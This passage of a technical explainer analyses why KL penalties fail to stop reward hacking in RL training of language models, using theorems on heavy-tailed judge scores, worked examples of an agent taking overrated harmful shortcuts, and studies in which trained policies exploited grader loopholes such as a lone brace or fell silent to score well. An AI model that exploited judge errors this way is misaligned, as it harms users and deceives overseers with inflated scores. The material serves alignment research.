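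The harmful actions also need known outcomes and several levels of severity. They should be actions the optimized policy would propose, because a judge that is safe for one policy may fail for another, as the reward models that scored code did.

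## Why a KL penalty fails when the judge's score is heavy-tailed

A judge is usually most reliable on the kinds of actions it was trained on, so developers try to keep the policy's actions close to those. Kwa and colleagues say this is the main purpose of the KL penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes the aim as letting the policy change enough to improve its behaviour, but not so much that it leaves the range where the score is reliable.

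KL divergence is an average, so an action the policy rarely takes adds little to it. If the judge scores that action highly enough, the gain in average score exceeds the penalty.

### What the penalty charges for a rare action

Suppose the base policy takes a certain kind of action with probability p. The optimized policy takes it with probability q and leaves the proportions among all other actions unchanged. Then

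KL = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

If the office agent's base policy wipes a server once in a million actions, raising that rate to once in a hundred adds 0.08 nats of KL divergence. If the base rate is a million times lower, at once in a trillion, raising it to once in a hundred adds 0.22 nats, less than three times as much.

The KL penalty for a text is infinite only if the text's probability p under the base policy is zero, and a language model gives almost every text some probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers base policies that imitate a trusted person. It interprets the KL penalty roughly as ruling out actions that the imitator predicts with certainty the person would never take. If the imitator is uncertain, it gives the action some probability, so the penalty is finite.

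When q is small, making an action more likely improves the penalized objective as long as the action's score exceeds the average by more than β · ln(q/p). The gain is proportional to the score, while the KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the action's rarity. For the high-scoring but extremely unlikely text that Kwa and colleagues found in their search with Starling, β would have to be below about 0.0014 for the gain to exceed the penalty. With a heavy tail, scores eventually grow faster than the logarithm of their rarity, so for any β, some actions score high enough to outweigh the penalty.

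### Theorem 1

Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, any target M and any ε above zero, there is another distribution whose mean is above M and whose KL divergence from the first is less than ε.

For the proof, set the base average to zero and let T(t) be the base policy's chance of a score above t.

1. Choose a number c above M and a threshold t above c. Multiply the probability of every score above t by the same factor, so that together they have probability c/t. Scale down the rest to make room.
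2. This moves a probability of c/t − T(t) from scores that average less than zero to scores that average more than t. The mean therefore rises by more than c − t · T(t). Because the base mean is finite, t · T(t) shrinks to zero as t grows, so for large t the new mean exceeds M.
3. The KL divergence is given by the formula above with q = c/t and p = T(t). The second term goes to zero, because nearly all the probability stays with the ordinary scores. The first term is at most (c/t) · ln(1/T(t)).
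4. Because the tail is heavy, T(t) eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every positive a, however small. Then ln(1/T(t)) is less than a · t, and the first term is less than a · c. Since a can be as small as desired, the KL divergence goes to zero.

The table shows the KL divergence in nats for c = 10. The lognormal here is a variable whose logarithm is a standard Gaussian.

| t | New chance of a score above t | Power law, T(t) = t⁻³ | Lognormal | Exponential, T(t) = e⁻ᵗ | Standard Gaussian |
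|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.038 | 10.0 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0009 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

With the two heavy tails, a more extreme policy has a smaller KL divergence. With the exponential tail, the divergence stays near 10 nats, and with the Gaussian tail, it grows in proportion to t.

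Suppose the agent that sells earthquake insurance adopts such a policy. The agent's judge overlooks earthquakes, so it scores each contract by its premium. If the base policy's premiums, in thousands of dollars, follow the power law in the table, starting at 1, they average $1,500. At t = 1,000, the new policy sells one contract in 100 with a premium above $1 million, compared with one in a billion under the base policy. Its average premium is about $16,500, and its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.15 nats.

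A stronger penalty only changes how extreme a policy must be for its gain to exceed its penalty. At β = 1,000, the policy with t = 1,000 has a gain of 15 and a penalty of 151. The policy with t = 1,000,000 has the same gain and a penalty of only 0.29. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum at any β. The usual formula for the best policy fails because it divides by the average of e^(U/β), which is infinite. Replacing the penalty with a fixed cap on KL doesn't help either, because any cap still allows policies with arbitrarily high scores.

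*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example that is closer to an ordinary procedure. With a small probability, a selector picks the largest of n heavy-tailed values, and otherwise it picks one at random. If that probability shrinks in proportion to 1/ln n as n grows, a KL-based measure of how much the choice depends on the values stays bounded, but the average chosen value grows without limit.

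The same trick works with best-of-n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that, under a mild condition, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 19.7 nats when n is one billion. An insurer that used this best-of-n policy for one contract in 100 and the base policy for the others would stay within 0.2 nats of the base policy and raise its average premium to about $15,000. Drawing a billion contracts to sell one is impractical, but training could in principle produce a policy that behaves the same way.

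### From scores to text

A language model writes a text token by token and the judge scores that text, so the model chooses its score only indirectly. Theorem 3 extends the earlier result to this setting.

The proof multiplies the probability of every complete text that scores above t by the same factor and scales down the others. Texts with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is the same whether it is computed over texts or over scores. A token-by-token policy can reproduce the new distribution exactly by sampling each token with its probability under that distribution, given the text so far.

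The log density ratio of a whole text is the sum of its tokens' log density ratios. Training programs use this to apply the penalty token by token, though they usually apply the score only at the end of the text, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains. In the example with t = 1,000, each high-scoring text becomes ten million times more likely, a log ratio of 16.1 nats. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, this makes each token only about 17% more likely than under the base policy.

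Theorem 3 has two main assumptions. The first is that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. This is true of writing, where the next state is the old text plus one token. The second is that the score depends only on the final state, as it does when a judge reads the finished text. Both hold for the office agent if its judge scores a proposed command before the command runs.

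The theorem's assumptions exclude agents whose score depends on how an unpredictable environment responds. A policy can make some actions more likely, but it can't control how the environment responds to them. Suppose an agent buys lottery tickets and the judge scores its winnings, which are heavy-tailed. If all tickets are equally good, no policy can raise the average score. The theorem's conclusion can still hold in an unpredictable environment if the actions' expected scores are heavy-tailed, because the agent can then apply the construction to its choice of action.

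### What a light tail guarantees

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, where the scores have a light tail under the base policy. A limit on KL then also limits the average score, and the gain over the base policy goes to zero as KL does.

The proof looks for the policy that reaches a given average score at the lowest KL. This policy multiplies base probabilities by an exponential of the score, and with a light tail its average score is finite. For a standard Gaussian, the calculation is simple. Multiplying by an exponential shifts the whole distribution by some amount m, which costs m²/2 nats, so the gain is √(2 · KL). Mroueh proves that

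gain ≤ √(2σ² · KL)

for every policy, whenever the score's tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σ². This bound depends only on the base policy's scores, so a better training method cannot exceed it.

With a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, a policy can raise the average of a standard Gaussian score from 0 to at most 0.55, and the average of an exponential score from 1 to at most about 1.65. With the same divergence, the insurer's average premium rose from 1.5 thousand to 16.5 thousand, and a larger c and t would raise it as high as desired.

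*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gain in score at the best policy for a given β is exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. It also shows how to estimate this gain from base-policy samples before any training. The proof that the estimate converges requires the true average of e^(U/β) to be finite. The average over any finite sample is finite even when the true average is not, so a developer with a heavy-tailed judge could compute a reasonable-looking limit on the score when no limit exists.

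### What happens to the true value

Theorem 1 concerns only the score, and Corollary 1 adds the true value V, which it assumes has a light tail. The errors give the score a heavy tail, so by Theorem 3 there are policies whose average score goes to infinity while their KL divergence goes to zero. By Theorem 2, applied to V instead of the score, the average true value approaches a level no higher than the base policy's as KL goes to zero.

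For example, suppose the true value V follows a standard Gaussian. The policy with t = 1,000,000 has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. It raises the average score by 15 but can raise the average true value by at most 0.024. This holds even if the judge's error depends on the true value.

The policy behaves like the base policy except in one case in 100,000, when it takes an action with an enormous score. An auditor who watched 10,000 of its actions would have a 90% chance of seeing none of these. The scores are easier to monitor than the actions, because almost all the gain comes from a few scores about a million times larger than usual. A developer who looks for outliers in the training log should notice any that occur there. This check fails when harmful actions get ordinary-looking scores, as they can when the score is bounded.

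### Theorem 4 and the independence assumption

Theorem 4 describes when optimization with a KL penalty works. Suppose the error X and the true value V are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and the distribution of U = X + V is continuous. Then, as β goes to zero, the average true value of the best policy goes to infinity.

Kwa and colleagues print only a sketch of a proof, but a formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues leads to a short one. For the best policy π at a given β, the change in average true value is

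E_π[V] − E_π₀[V] = Cov( V, e^(U/β) ) / E[ e^(U/β) ],

where the covariance and the average on the right are taken over the base policy's actions. If X and V are independent, e^(U/β) splits into e^(V/β) and e^(X/β), and the error's factor cancels. The policy then favours actions by their true value, exactly as it would with a perfect judge. Suppose V has a standard deviation of 1, X has a standard deviation of 2, and both are Gaussian with mean zero. At β = 1 the average true value is 1 and the average error is 4. At β = 0.1 they are 10 and 40. Most of the score is error, but the true value still grows.

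This argument holds only if the average of e^(U/β) is finite at every β, which requires tails lighter than exponential. In the earlier example, half the actions are worth 0, half are worth 10, and the errors are exponential with mean 10. As β falls toward 10, the average score goes to infinity, but the average true value only approaches 7.31, the same level threshold selection reached. At β = 10 and below, the objective has no maximum.

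Independence matters even more. In the earlier example, the judge's errors are Gaussian, so no tail is heavy, but their standard deviation is 1 on safe actions, which are worth 0, and 3 on dangerous actions, which are worth −5. Dangerous actions make up 1% of the base policy's actions. With β = 1, the best policy takes them 0.4% of the time, so optimization has made it slightly safer. With β = 0.5, it takes them 80% of the time, and the average true value is −4.0.

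Real judges probably violate the independence assumption. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post that develops the threshold version of these results, points out that more complicated plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate. There are exceptions, such as formal proofs, which can be excellent and easy to check. Kwa and colleagues also see evidence of dependence in other researchers' earlier experiments, where true performance fell as policies moved further from the base policy. Kwa and colleagues' own measurements suggest that reward models have light-tailed errors, which should not cause such a fall if they are independent. They think dependence is the most likely explanation, though the reward models in those earlier experiments may also have had heavier-tailed errors.

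They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

### Existence is not the same as training

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that certain policies exist, but not that training finds them. An action that the base policy takes one time in a billion may never occur during training. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and think it more likely that the average score and the KL divergence both grow without limit, in which case the true value could grow too.

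*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that well-tuned training with a KL constraint kept small language models close to the base policy, although the result was sensitive to the size of the penalty. Training without a base policy to compare with was fragile. These findings are encouraging, but closeness in KL is weak evidence against the failure in Theorem 1, because the policies that fail there are also very close to the base policy.

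Kwa and colleagues reply that some common setups favour these policies, such as capping KL or adjusting β during training to keep KL near a target. They imagine an AI that can change the true quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error in the judge, and how extreme the exploited errors are. More extreme errors raise the score so much that using KL to improve quality stops being worthwhile.

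Suppose that under the base policy, quality is a standard Gaussian and the exploitable error in the judge's score exceeds t with probability t⁻³. If KL is capped at 1 nat, an AI that uses the whole nat to improve quality raises its average score by 1.4. If it instead uses the nat to make errors above one million more likely, it can exploit them 2.7% of the time and raise its average score by about 40,000. Moving a hundredth of a nat back to quality would then raise quality by 0.14 but lower the average score by about 400. Under this cap, the highest-scoring policies leave quality almost at its base level.

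The other setup is an objective that caps the benefit of a high average score, for instance by passing the average through a function that levels off. Once the average is high enough, the only way to improve the objective further is to lower the KL divergence. Every near-optimal policy is then almost identical to the base policy, apart from its rare extreme actions. Capping each individual score instead of the average works differently, because it removes the heavy tail.

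### Whether "catastrophic" is the right word

Readers may object that "catastrophic Goodhart" is the wrong term, since ending up no better than the base policy is not a catastrophe. A company could even take the result as reassurance that optimizing a flawed score does no harm, even in the worst case.

The name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for a network completely losing an old skill when it learns a new one. The name fits in that sense because the entire benefit of optimization disappears. How bad this is depends on the base policy. If developers rely on optimization to make a capable but unsafe model safe, a return to the base level leaves it unsafe, and its excellent scores would hide this.

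By some other researchers' definitions, catastrophic Goodhart is a weak form of Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when excessive optimization is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi keep both terms, but define the strong form as the true goal falling to its lowest possible value. They also add a benign form, in which the score becomes less and less informative but the true goal still reaches its maximum.

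The word "weak" could also mislead, because Corollary 1 gives only an upper bound on the true value. Suppose earthquakes cost the insurer, on average, twice the premium on each contract with a premium above $1 million. The average loss on each of these contracts then equals the judge's score for it. The policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats raises the average score by $15,000 per contract and lowers the average true value by about the same amount. Whenever harms have a heavy tail under the base policy, Theorem 1 applies to the harm itself, so a policy can cause arbitrarily large average harm with almost no KL divergence.

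### Bounding the score

A score with an upper limit has no heavy upper tail, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it. For a judge that scores actions from 0 to 10, Mroueh bounds the gain by 5 · √(2 · KL), which is 2.7 points at 0.15 nats and 0.12 points at 0.0003 nats. Mroueh considers bounded scores unrealistic for reward models, because most end in a layer that can output any number, but a consequence judge that grades from 0 to 10 is bounded by design.

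Developers can also clip a score that has no natural limit, but then the agent may ignore huge losses, as in the earlier case of trading profits. Suppose the trading agent has two strategies. The first earns $0.1 million every day. The second earns $0.5 million on 99% of days and loses $100 million on the other 1%, for an average loss of about $0.5 million a day. If the developers clip each day's result to between −$1 million and $1 million, the second strategy appears to earn $0.485 million a day, almost five times as much as the first. Clipping protects against overestimated profits, but it also hides the size of large losses, even when the judge predicts them correctly.

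Because the theorem concerns only the upper tail, the developers could clip the gains and count the losses in full. The agent would then choose the first strategy. But it would also reject a strategy that loses $0.1 million on 99% of days and gains $1 billion on the other 1%, even though that strategy makes an average profit of $9.9 million a day. Clipping the gains also doesn't prevent losses that the judge fails to predict.

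A gentler option is to compress the scores. Taking logarithms of the insurer's premiums turns their power law into an exponential distribution, which has a light tail. A premium of $1 million then scores 6.9 and one of $10,000 scores 2.3, so a premium a hundred times larger scores only three times higher. Zhang and colleagues did the reverse in an experiment, creating heavy tails by raising ordinary reward scores to powers as high as the tenth while keeping their signs. This left the ranking of the answers unchanged. A change that preserves the ranking does not affect best-of-n, but it can completely change which policy is favoured when training uses a KL penalty.

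Kwa and colleagues note that rescaling can be harmless when the score was never the true objective. For instance, researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip each change in the game's score to between −1 and 1.

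## When the score is bounded but the harm is not

A consequence judge typically grades actions on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1. Developers also convert unlimited scores to such a scale. The method in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts the reward of a reference response and passes the difference through a sigmoid, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A bounded score prevents the runaway average score in Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 1, but the harm can still be as large as before, and a small KL divergence does not keep the harm small.

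### How much harm a KL limit allows

Let H be the harm an action does. For any policy π and any positive number k,

E_π[H] ≤ ( KL(π‖π₀) + ln E_π₀[e^(kH)] ) / k.

The proof compares π with the policy that multiplies every base probability by e^(kH) and rescales. The KL divergence of π from that policy is KL(π‖π₀) − k · E_π[H] + ln E_π₀[e^(kH)]. KL divergence is never negative, so rearranging gives the bound. The bound holds for any judge because it does not include the judge's score.

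If harm under the base policy is exponential with a mean of 1, the best choice of k gives an upper limit of 1.46 on the average harm of any policy within 0.08 nats of the base policy. If harm has a heavy tail, the average of e^(kH) is infinite for every positive k, so the bound puts no limit on average harm.

A better proof could not lower that limit, because Theorem 1 applies to heavy-tailed harm as well as to heavy-tailed scores. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) proves a stronger version for a firm that distrusts its model of losses. If losses have a tail heavier than exponential under that model, then within any KL divergence of it, however small, some models have an infinite average loss.

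Raising the chance of wiping a server from one in a million to one in a hundred took only 0.08 nats in the earlier example. Under the power law used earlier, P(H > h) = h^−1.5, the average harm is 3 and harms above 10,000 have a base probability of one in a million. With the same 0.08 nats, a policy can cause harms above 10,000 in 1% of its actions, which raises the average harm to about 300. It can instead cause harms above 100 million in 0.4% of its actions, which raises the average to about 1.2 million.

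Even when harm has a physical limit, the worst case can be large. If no harm can exceed one million, a policy within 0.08 nats of the base policy can still cause harms above 500,000 in 0.6% of its actions. Its average harm is then about 4,000, more than a thousand times the base policy's average.

These are the worst policies within a KL limit, but training on the judge's score does not reward harm for its own sake. How much harm the trained policy does depends on which actions the judge scores highly.

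### The best policy under a KL penalty

The policy that maximizes E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀) is the one given at the start, which multiplies base probabilities by e^(U/β). To derive it, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a multiplier λ for the requirement that probabilities sum to one, and sets the derivative for each action a to zero:

U(a) − β · ( ln( π(a) / π₀(a) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

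The logarithm of the density ratio is therefore U(a)/β plus a constant that is the same for all actions. Solving for π(a) gives

π*(a) = π₀(a) · e^(U(a)/β) / Z, where Z = E_π₀[e^(U/β)].

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as a belief update, with the base policy as the prior and e^(U/β) as the evidence. When the judge misses a harm, the action keeps a high score, which then counts as evidence in its favour.

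If scores lie between 0 and 1, e^(U/β) is at most e^(1/β) and Z is at least 1, so no action can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it is under the base policy. At β = 0.1, this cap is e^10, or about 22,000. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the same kind of cap for rewards between 0 and any maximum.

The cap also limits the average harm to 22,000 times the base policy's average. This holds even for heavy-tailed harm, provided the base average is finite, so a penalty on a bounded score offers some protection that a KL limit alone does not. In practice, the limit is often tighter. Z is at least e^(Ū/β), where Ū is the base policy's average score, so the density ratio is at most e^((1 − Ū)/β). With an average score of 0.5 and β = 0.1, that is about 150, which is still a weak safeguard against a harm that the base policy causes once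 in a thousand actions.

### A shortcut with a missed harm

Suppose the office agent has three kinds of action.

| Action | Base probability | Judge score U | True value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shortcut with a missed harm | 0.1% | 1.0 | −1,000 |

At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies these probabilities by e^5 ≈ 148, e^8 ≈ 2,981 and e^10 ≈ 22,026. The products are 146.8, 29.8 and 22.0, which add up to 198.6. The best policy therefore takes ordinary actions 74% of the time, good ones 15% and shortcuts 22.0/198.6 ≈ 11%. The next table repeats the calculation for other penalties.

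| Penalty β | Cap on the density ratio, e^(1/β) | Shortcuts | KL in nats | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | – | 0.1% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.16% | 0.0007 | 0.50 | −1.1 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.2% | 0.05 | 0.52 | −11 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 11% | 0.71 | 0.60 | −110 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 81% | 5.7 | 0.95 | −814 |

At β = 0.1, the average score rises by 0.1, while the true value falls from about −0.5 to −110. A developer who watched scores and KL divergence would see modest progress and a policy still fairly close to the base policy. At β = 0.2, the KL divergence is only 0.05 nats, but the policy is already about twenty times worse than the base.

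No finite β removes the drift in this example. Even at β = 1, where the agent has learned almost nothing from the judge, the average loss more than doubles. In the limit of a strong penalty, a little optimization raises the true value only if score and true value are positively correlated under the base policy. Here one rare kind of action, the shortcut, makes the correlation negative. The correlation would be positive if the shortcut's true value were above about −1.3.

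Lowering the shortcut's score works much better. With β fixed at 0.1:

| Shortcut's score | Shortcuts | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11% | −110 |
| 0.8 | 1.7% | −16 |
| 0.6 | 0.23% | −1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.08% | −0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.03% | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.0006% | 0.5 |

The optimized policy's average true value is higher than the base policy's when the shortcut scores below about 0.52. The judge therefore only has to detect enough of the problem to score the shortcut no higher than an ordinary action, and doesn't have to predict a loss of 1,000. A shortcut that ties with the good actions at 0.8 still does serious damage, because it competes mostly with ordinary actions, which score 0.5. An action becomes more likely exactly when its score exceeds β · ln Z, which at β = 0.1 is just above the ordinary score.

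The drift can also disappear if the shortcut is rare enough. If the shortcut keeps its score of 1.0, optimization at β = 0.1 raises the average true value only when the base policy takes such shortcuts less than once in about 2.6 million actions. A test of ordinary size could not confirm a rate that low.

### Why real penalties can protect less

Developers often use penalty coefficients much smaller than 0.1. The training runs in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which studies mathematical reasoning, use 0.001 at first and 0.01 later. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 on school mathematics problems. Both papers use the training method GRPO, at least for comparison. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation within a group of responses, so these coefficients are not directly the β of the formula. For scores between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most about 0.5, so the division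 makes the penalty even weaker relative to the original scores. Even β = 0.01 gives a cap of about 10⁴³, which is too large to exclude anything of practical interest.

Some developers also periodically reset the reference policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does this so that the model can keep improving, because the KL penalty stabilizes training and counteracts overfitting to spurious rewards but increasingly dominates as training continues and the updates shrink. If training reached the optimum before each reset, every round would multiply the probabilities by e^(U/β), and two rounds at β = 0.2 would have the same effect as one at β = 0.1. In the example, the share of shortcuts would be 1.2% after one round, 11% after two and 81% after four. The KL divergence from the latest reference would not measure how far the policy had moved from the original one.

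The cap also weakens when an agent receives a score at every step. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, notes that if the environment responds predictably and each of n steps is scored from 0 to 1, the cap on a whole course of action is e^(n/β). For ten steps at β = 0.1, this is again about 10⁴³. The original cap still applies when the agent receives a single score at the end, as the office agent does for its proposed command.

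The argument for the n-step cap fails if the environment responds unpredictably. In a predictable environment, the factors for successive steps cancel, leaving only the total score and the starting point. They no longer cancel when outcomes depend on chance. Liu proves a weaker, power-law guarantee, under which the optimized policy can multiply the probability of very rare courses of action by more than any fixed factor. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a policy that exactly maximizes the penalized objective.

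Real training only approximates that maximum. The derivation in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* implies that any policy π falls short of the optimal objective by exactly β · KL(π‖π*). At β = 0.1, a policy that falls short by 0.001 is therefore 0.01 nats from the optimum, which is enough to raise an action's probability from one in a million to about one in 640. In the shortcut example, that shortfall is only 4% of what optimization gains on the objective. The harm bound also holds with π* in place of the base policy, so if harm has a heavy tail, a nearly optimal policy can do unlimited average harm. This does not establish whether training would produce such a policy.

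### Low average error is not enough

The judge in the shortcut example is accurate by ordinary measures. It gives the exact true value for 99.9% of the base policy's actions, and its average error is about 0.1% of the range between the best and worst true values. After optimization at β = 0.1, the policy's true value falls short of the best possible value by 11% of that range. At β = 0.05, it falls short by 81%.

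Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study this mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They compare a learned reward's average error on a data distribution with the regret of a policy optimized for that reward, meaning how far the policy's true value falls below the best achievable. For a fixed data distribution that covers every possibility, a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have that error and still lead to high regret. They show that similar problems persist when training penalizes distance from a reference policy, as RLHF does.

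Both results can be true because an average error of ε allows an error of ε/p on an action with probability p. If developers know the probability of the rarest action in the data, they can require an average error small enough to limit the error on that action too. For an agent that writes long commands, that probability is so small that no realistic test could establish the required accuracy.

The theorems cover environments with finitely many states and actions. The negative ones are worst-case results, showing that some reward model with a low average error leads to high regret, not that a typical one does. The worst case is more plausible than usual for a consequence judge, because missed harms put the largest errors on rare, high-scoring actions such as shortcuts.

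Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about training on a fixed set of human comparisons. The reward model is reliable only for responses that those comparisons cover, and a KL penalty does too little to keep the policy near them. They construct a case in which every strength of the KL penalty either lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors or makes it unacceptably cautious. They assume that the true reward is bounded, so this failure doesn't require enormous harms. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) likewise shows how responses that the data cover poorly can mislead the optimized policy.

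### A base policy that cannot rule things out

The shortcut's base probability of 0.1% matters for all these results. A base policy that imitates trustworthy people may not reduce that probability to zero, because an imitator gives some probability to any action it is uncertain about. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that even a good imitator has to be uncertain in unfamiliar situations, because it has not seen what those people would do there.

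They prove this for an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of a person's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter programs. Suppose something unprecedented happens, such as the agent being about to email the White House for the first time.

1. For every model of the person, there is another that behaves identically until this event and then pursues the highest score.
2. The second model needs a slightly longer program, say by L bits, so its initial weight is at least 2^−L times that of the first.
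3. Until the event, both models make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.
4. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore still gives the score-seeking behaviour a share of at least about 2^−L. A policy that adopts this behaviour has a KL divergence of at most about L bits, or 0.69 · L nats.

This penalty covers the agent's whole remaining lifetime. It depends on how simple the event and the scoring rule are, but not on how safely the people behaved. The complexity of the simplest unprecedented event increases with more data, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

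Cohen and colleagues state the theorem for a cap on KL and a lifetime score between 0 and 1. A KL penalty is safer if the agent receives only one such score, because the gain is at most 1, so the best policy's KL divergence can't exceed 1/β. If the agent receives a score for every action, the total gain can exceed a one-time penalty. With L = 1,000 and β = 0.1, switching to the score-seeking behaviour incurs a penalty of about 69 points. An extra 0.1 per action offsets this after about 700 actions.

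The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model, as the base policy. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral also wrote the student's replies. A classifier scored how positive each reply was, from 0 to 1. They first tried a constant KL penalty, but either the penalty had no effect once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, or the agent never learned anything. They then gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

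With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and each empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because silence is easy to predict once it has begun. With 10 nats, the agent fell silent less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it preferred the base model's to the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

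A KL budget of 10 nats roughly allows a policy to routinely do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations, since e^10 is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent after a student writes "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the people the imitator copies. If a person never takes an action that the imitator takes once in a thousand times, the person's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the imitator then has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

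The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that nobody can compute, and it matters for safety only if near-maximal scores are dangerous and the agent is capable enough to find the behaviour that achieves them. The experiment used a real model, but the resulting behaviour, silence, was rude rather than catastrophic. The experiment also did not test whether high-scoring behaviour is generally simple, because silence would be simple under any scoring rule.

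Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person, so an action the person would never take stays impossible. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such an imitator for language models. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

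## Whether training finds the actions the judge misses

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty assigns a probability to every action, including actions that no policy has ever taken. But training updates the policy using only the actions it takes during the run. If the policy never takes an overrated action, the judge never scores that action, and training doesn't directly raise its probability.

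### An action has to come up before training can reinforce it

Suppose the office agent's base policy wipes a server once in a million actions, and the judge would score this 10. A run with 100,000 sampled actions has about a 10% chance of including a wipe (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000). A single wipe would also have little effect on training, because each update changes the policy's probabilities only slightly.

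Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how many occurrences it takes. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on math problems, and the only reward came from a language model that judged whether the answer was correct. Such judges have known loopholes. Some accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. The policy wrote 256 responses per training step, so a loophole that makes up a share p of its responses and that the judge accepts with probability a initially earns

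256 · p · a

rewarded responses per step. Lyu and colleagues call this rate the loophole's exposure.

The untrained model almost never used any of the 14 types of loophole studied (19 times in 174,760 responses), and the policy found none of them in three control runs of 300 steps. The researchers therefore planted loopholes in the fine-tuning data to make them more common. In all 12 main runs in which the policy came to exploit a loophole, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure, which was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. In a later test, a judge accepted one loophole 90% of the time and another 61%, but the policy exploited the less accepted one first because it produced it several times as often.

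In the main runs, no loophole with an exposure below 1.92 took off, and the loopholes that took off had first collected 234 to 804 rewarded responses. In the earlier example, the base policy took the shortcut with the missed harm 0.1% of the time. That shortcut's exposure would be 0.26, so collecting that many rewarded responses at the initial rate would take about 900 to 3,100 steps. A 300-step run would probably leave the shortcut rare, although the optimal policy at β = 0.1 takes it 11% of the time. For an action with a probability of one in a million, collecting as many rewards at the initial rate would take at least 234 million responses.

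These thresholds come from one small model, and they describe when a loophole becomes common. Lyu and colleagues counted a loophole as exploited once its share of test outputs had risen by at least five percentage points. A severe harm matters at much lower rates. If training raised the rate of wiping servers from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the expected harm would grow a hundredfold, but a test like this would not detect the change.

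### What weakens the limit

Longer training is the simplest way past the limit. With three million samples, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-million action at least once is 95%. Longer training can also change which loophole the policy uses. Once a policy exploits one loophole in most of its responses, another behavior can spread only if the judge accepts it even more often. In three of four runs with two planted loopholes, the loophole the judge accepted more often appeared later but had replaced the other by step 300. By analogy, an agent trained for long enough might move toward the harms its judge misses most reliably.

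Difficult tasks help loopholes too. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, exploitation occurred only on problems the base model usually failed. Their training method, GRPO, compares each response with the others in its group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted response gets an advantage of

√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) ).

This is 2.5 if the judge accepts only one response and 0.35 if it accepts seven. An office agent would therefore learn a shortcut fastest on tasks where careful work rarely scores well.

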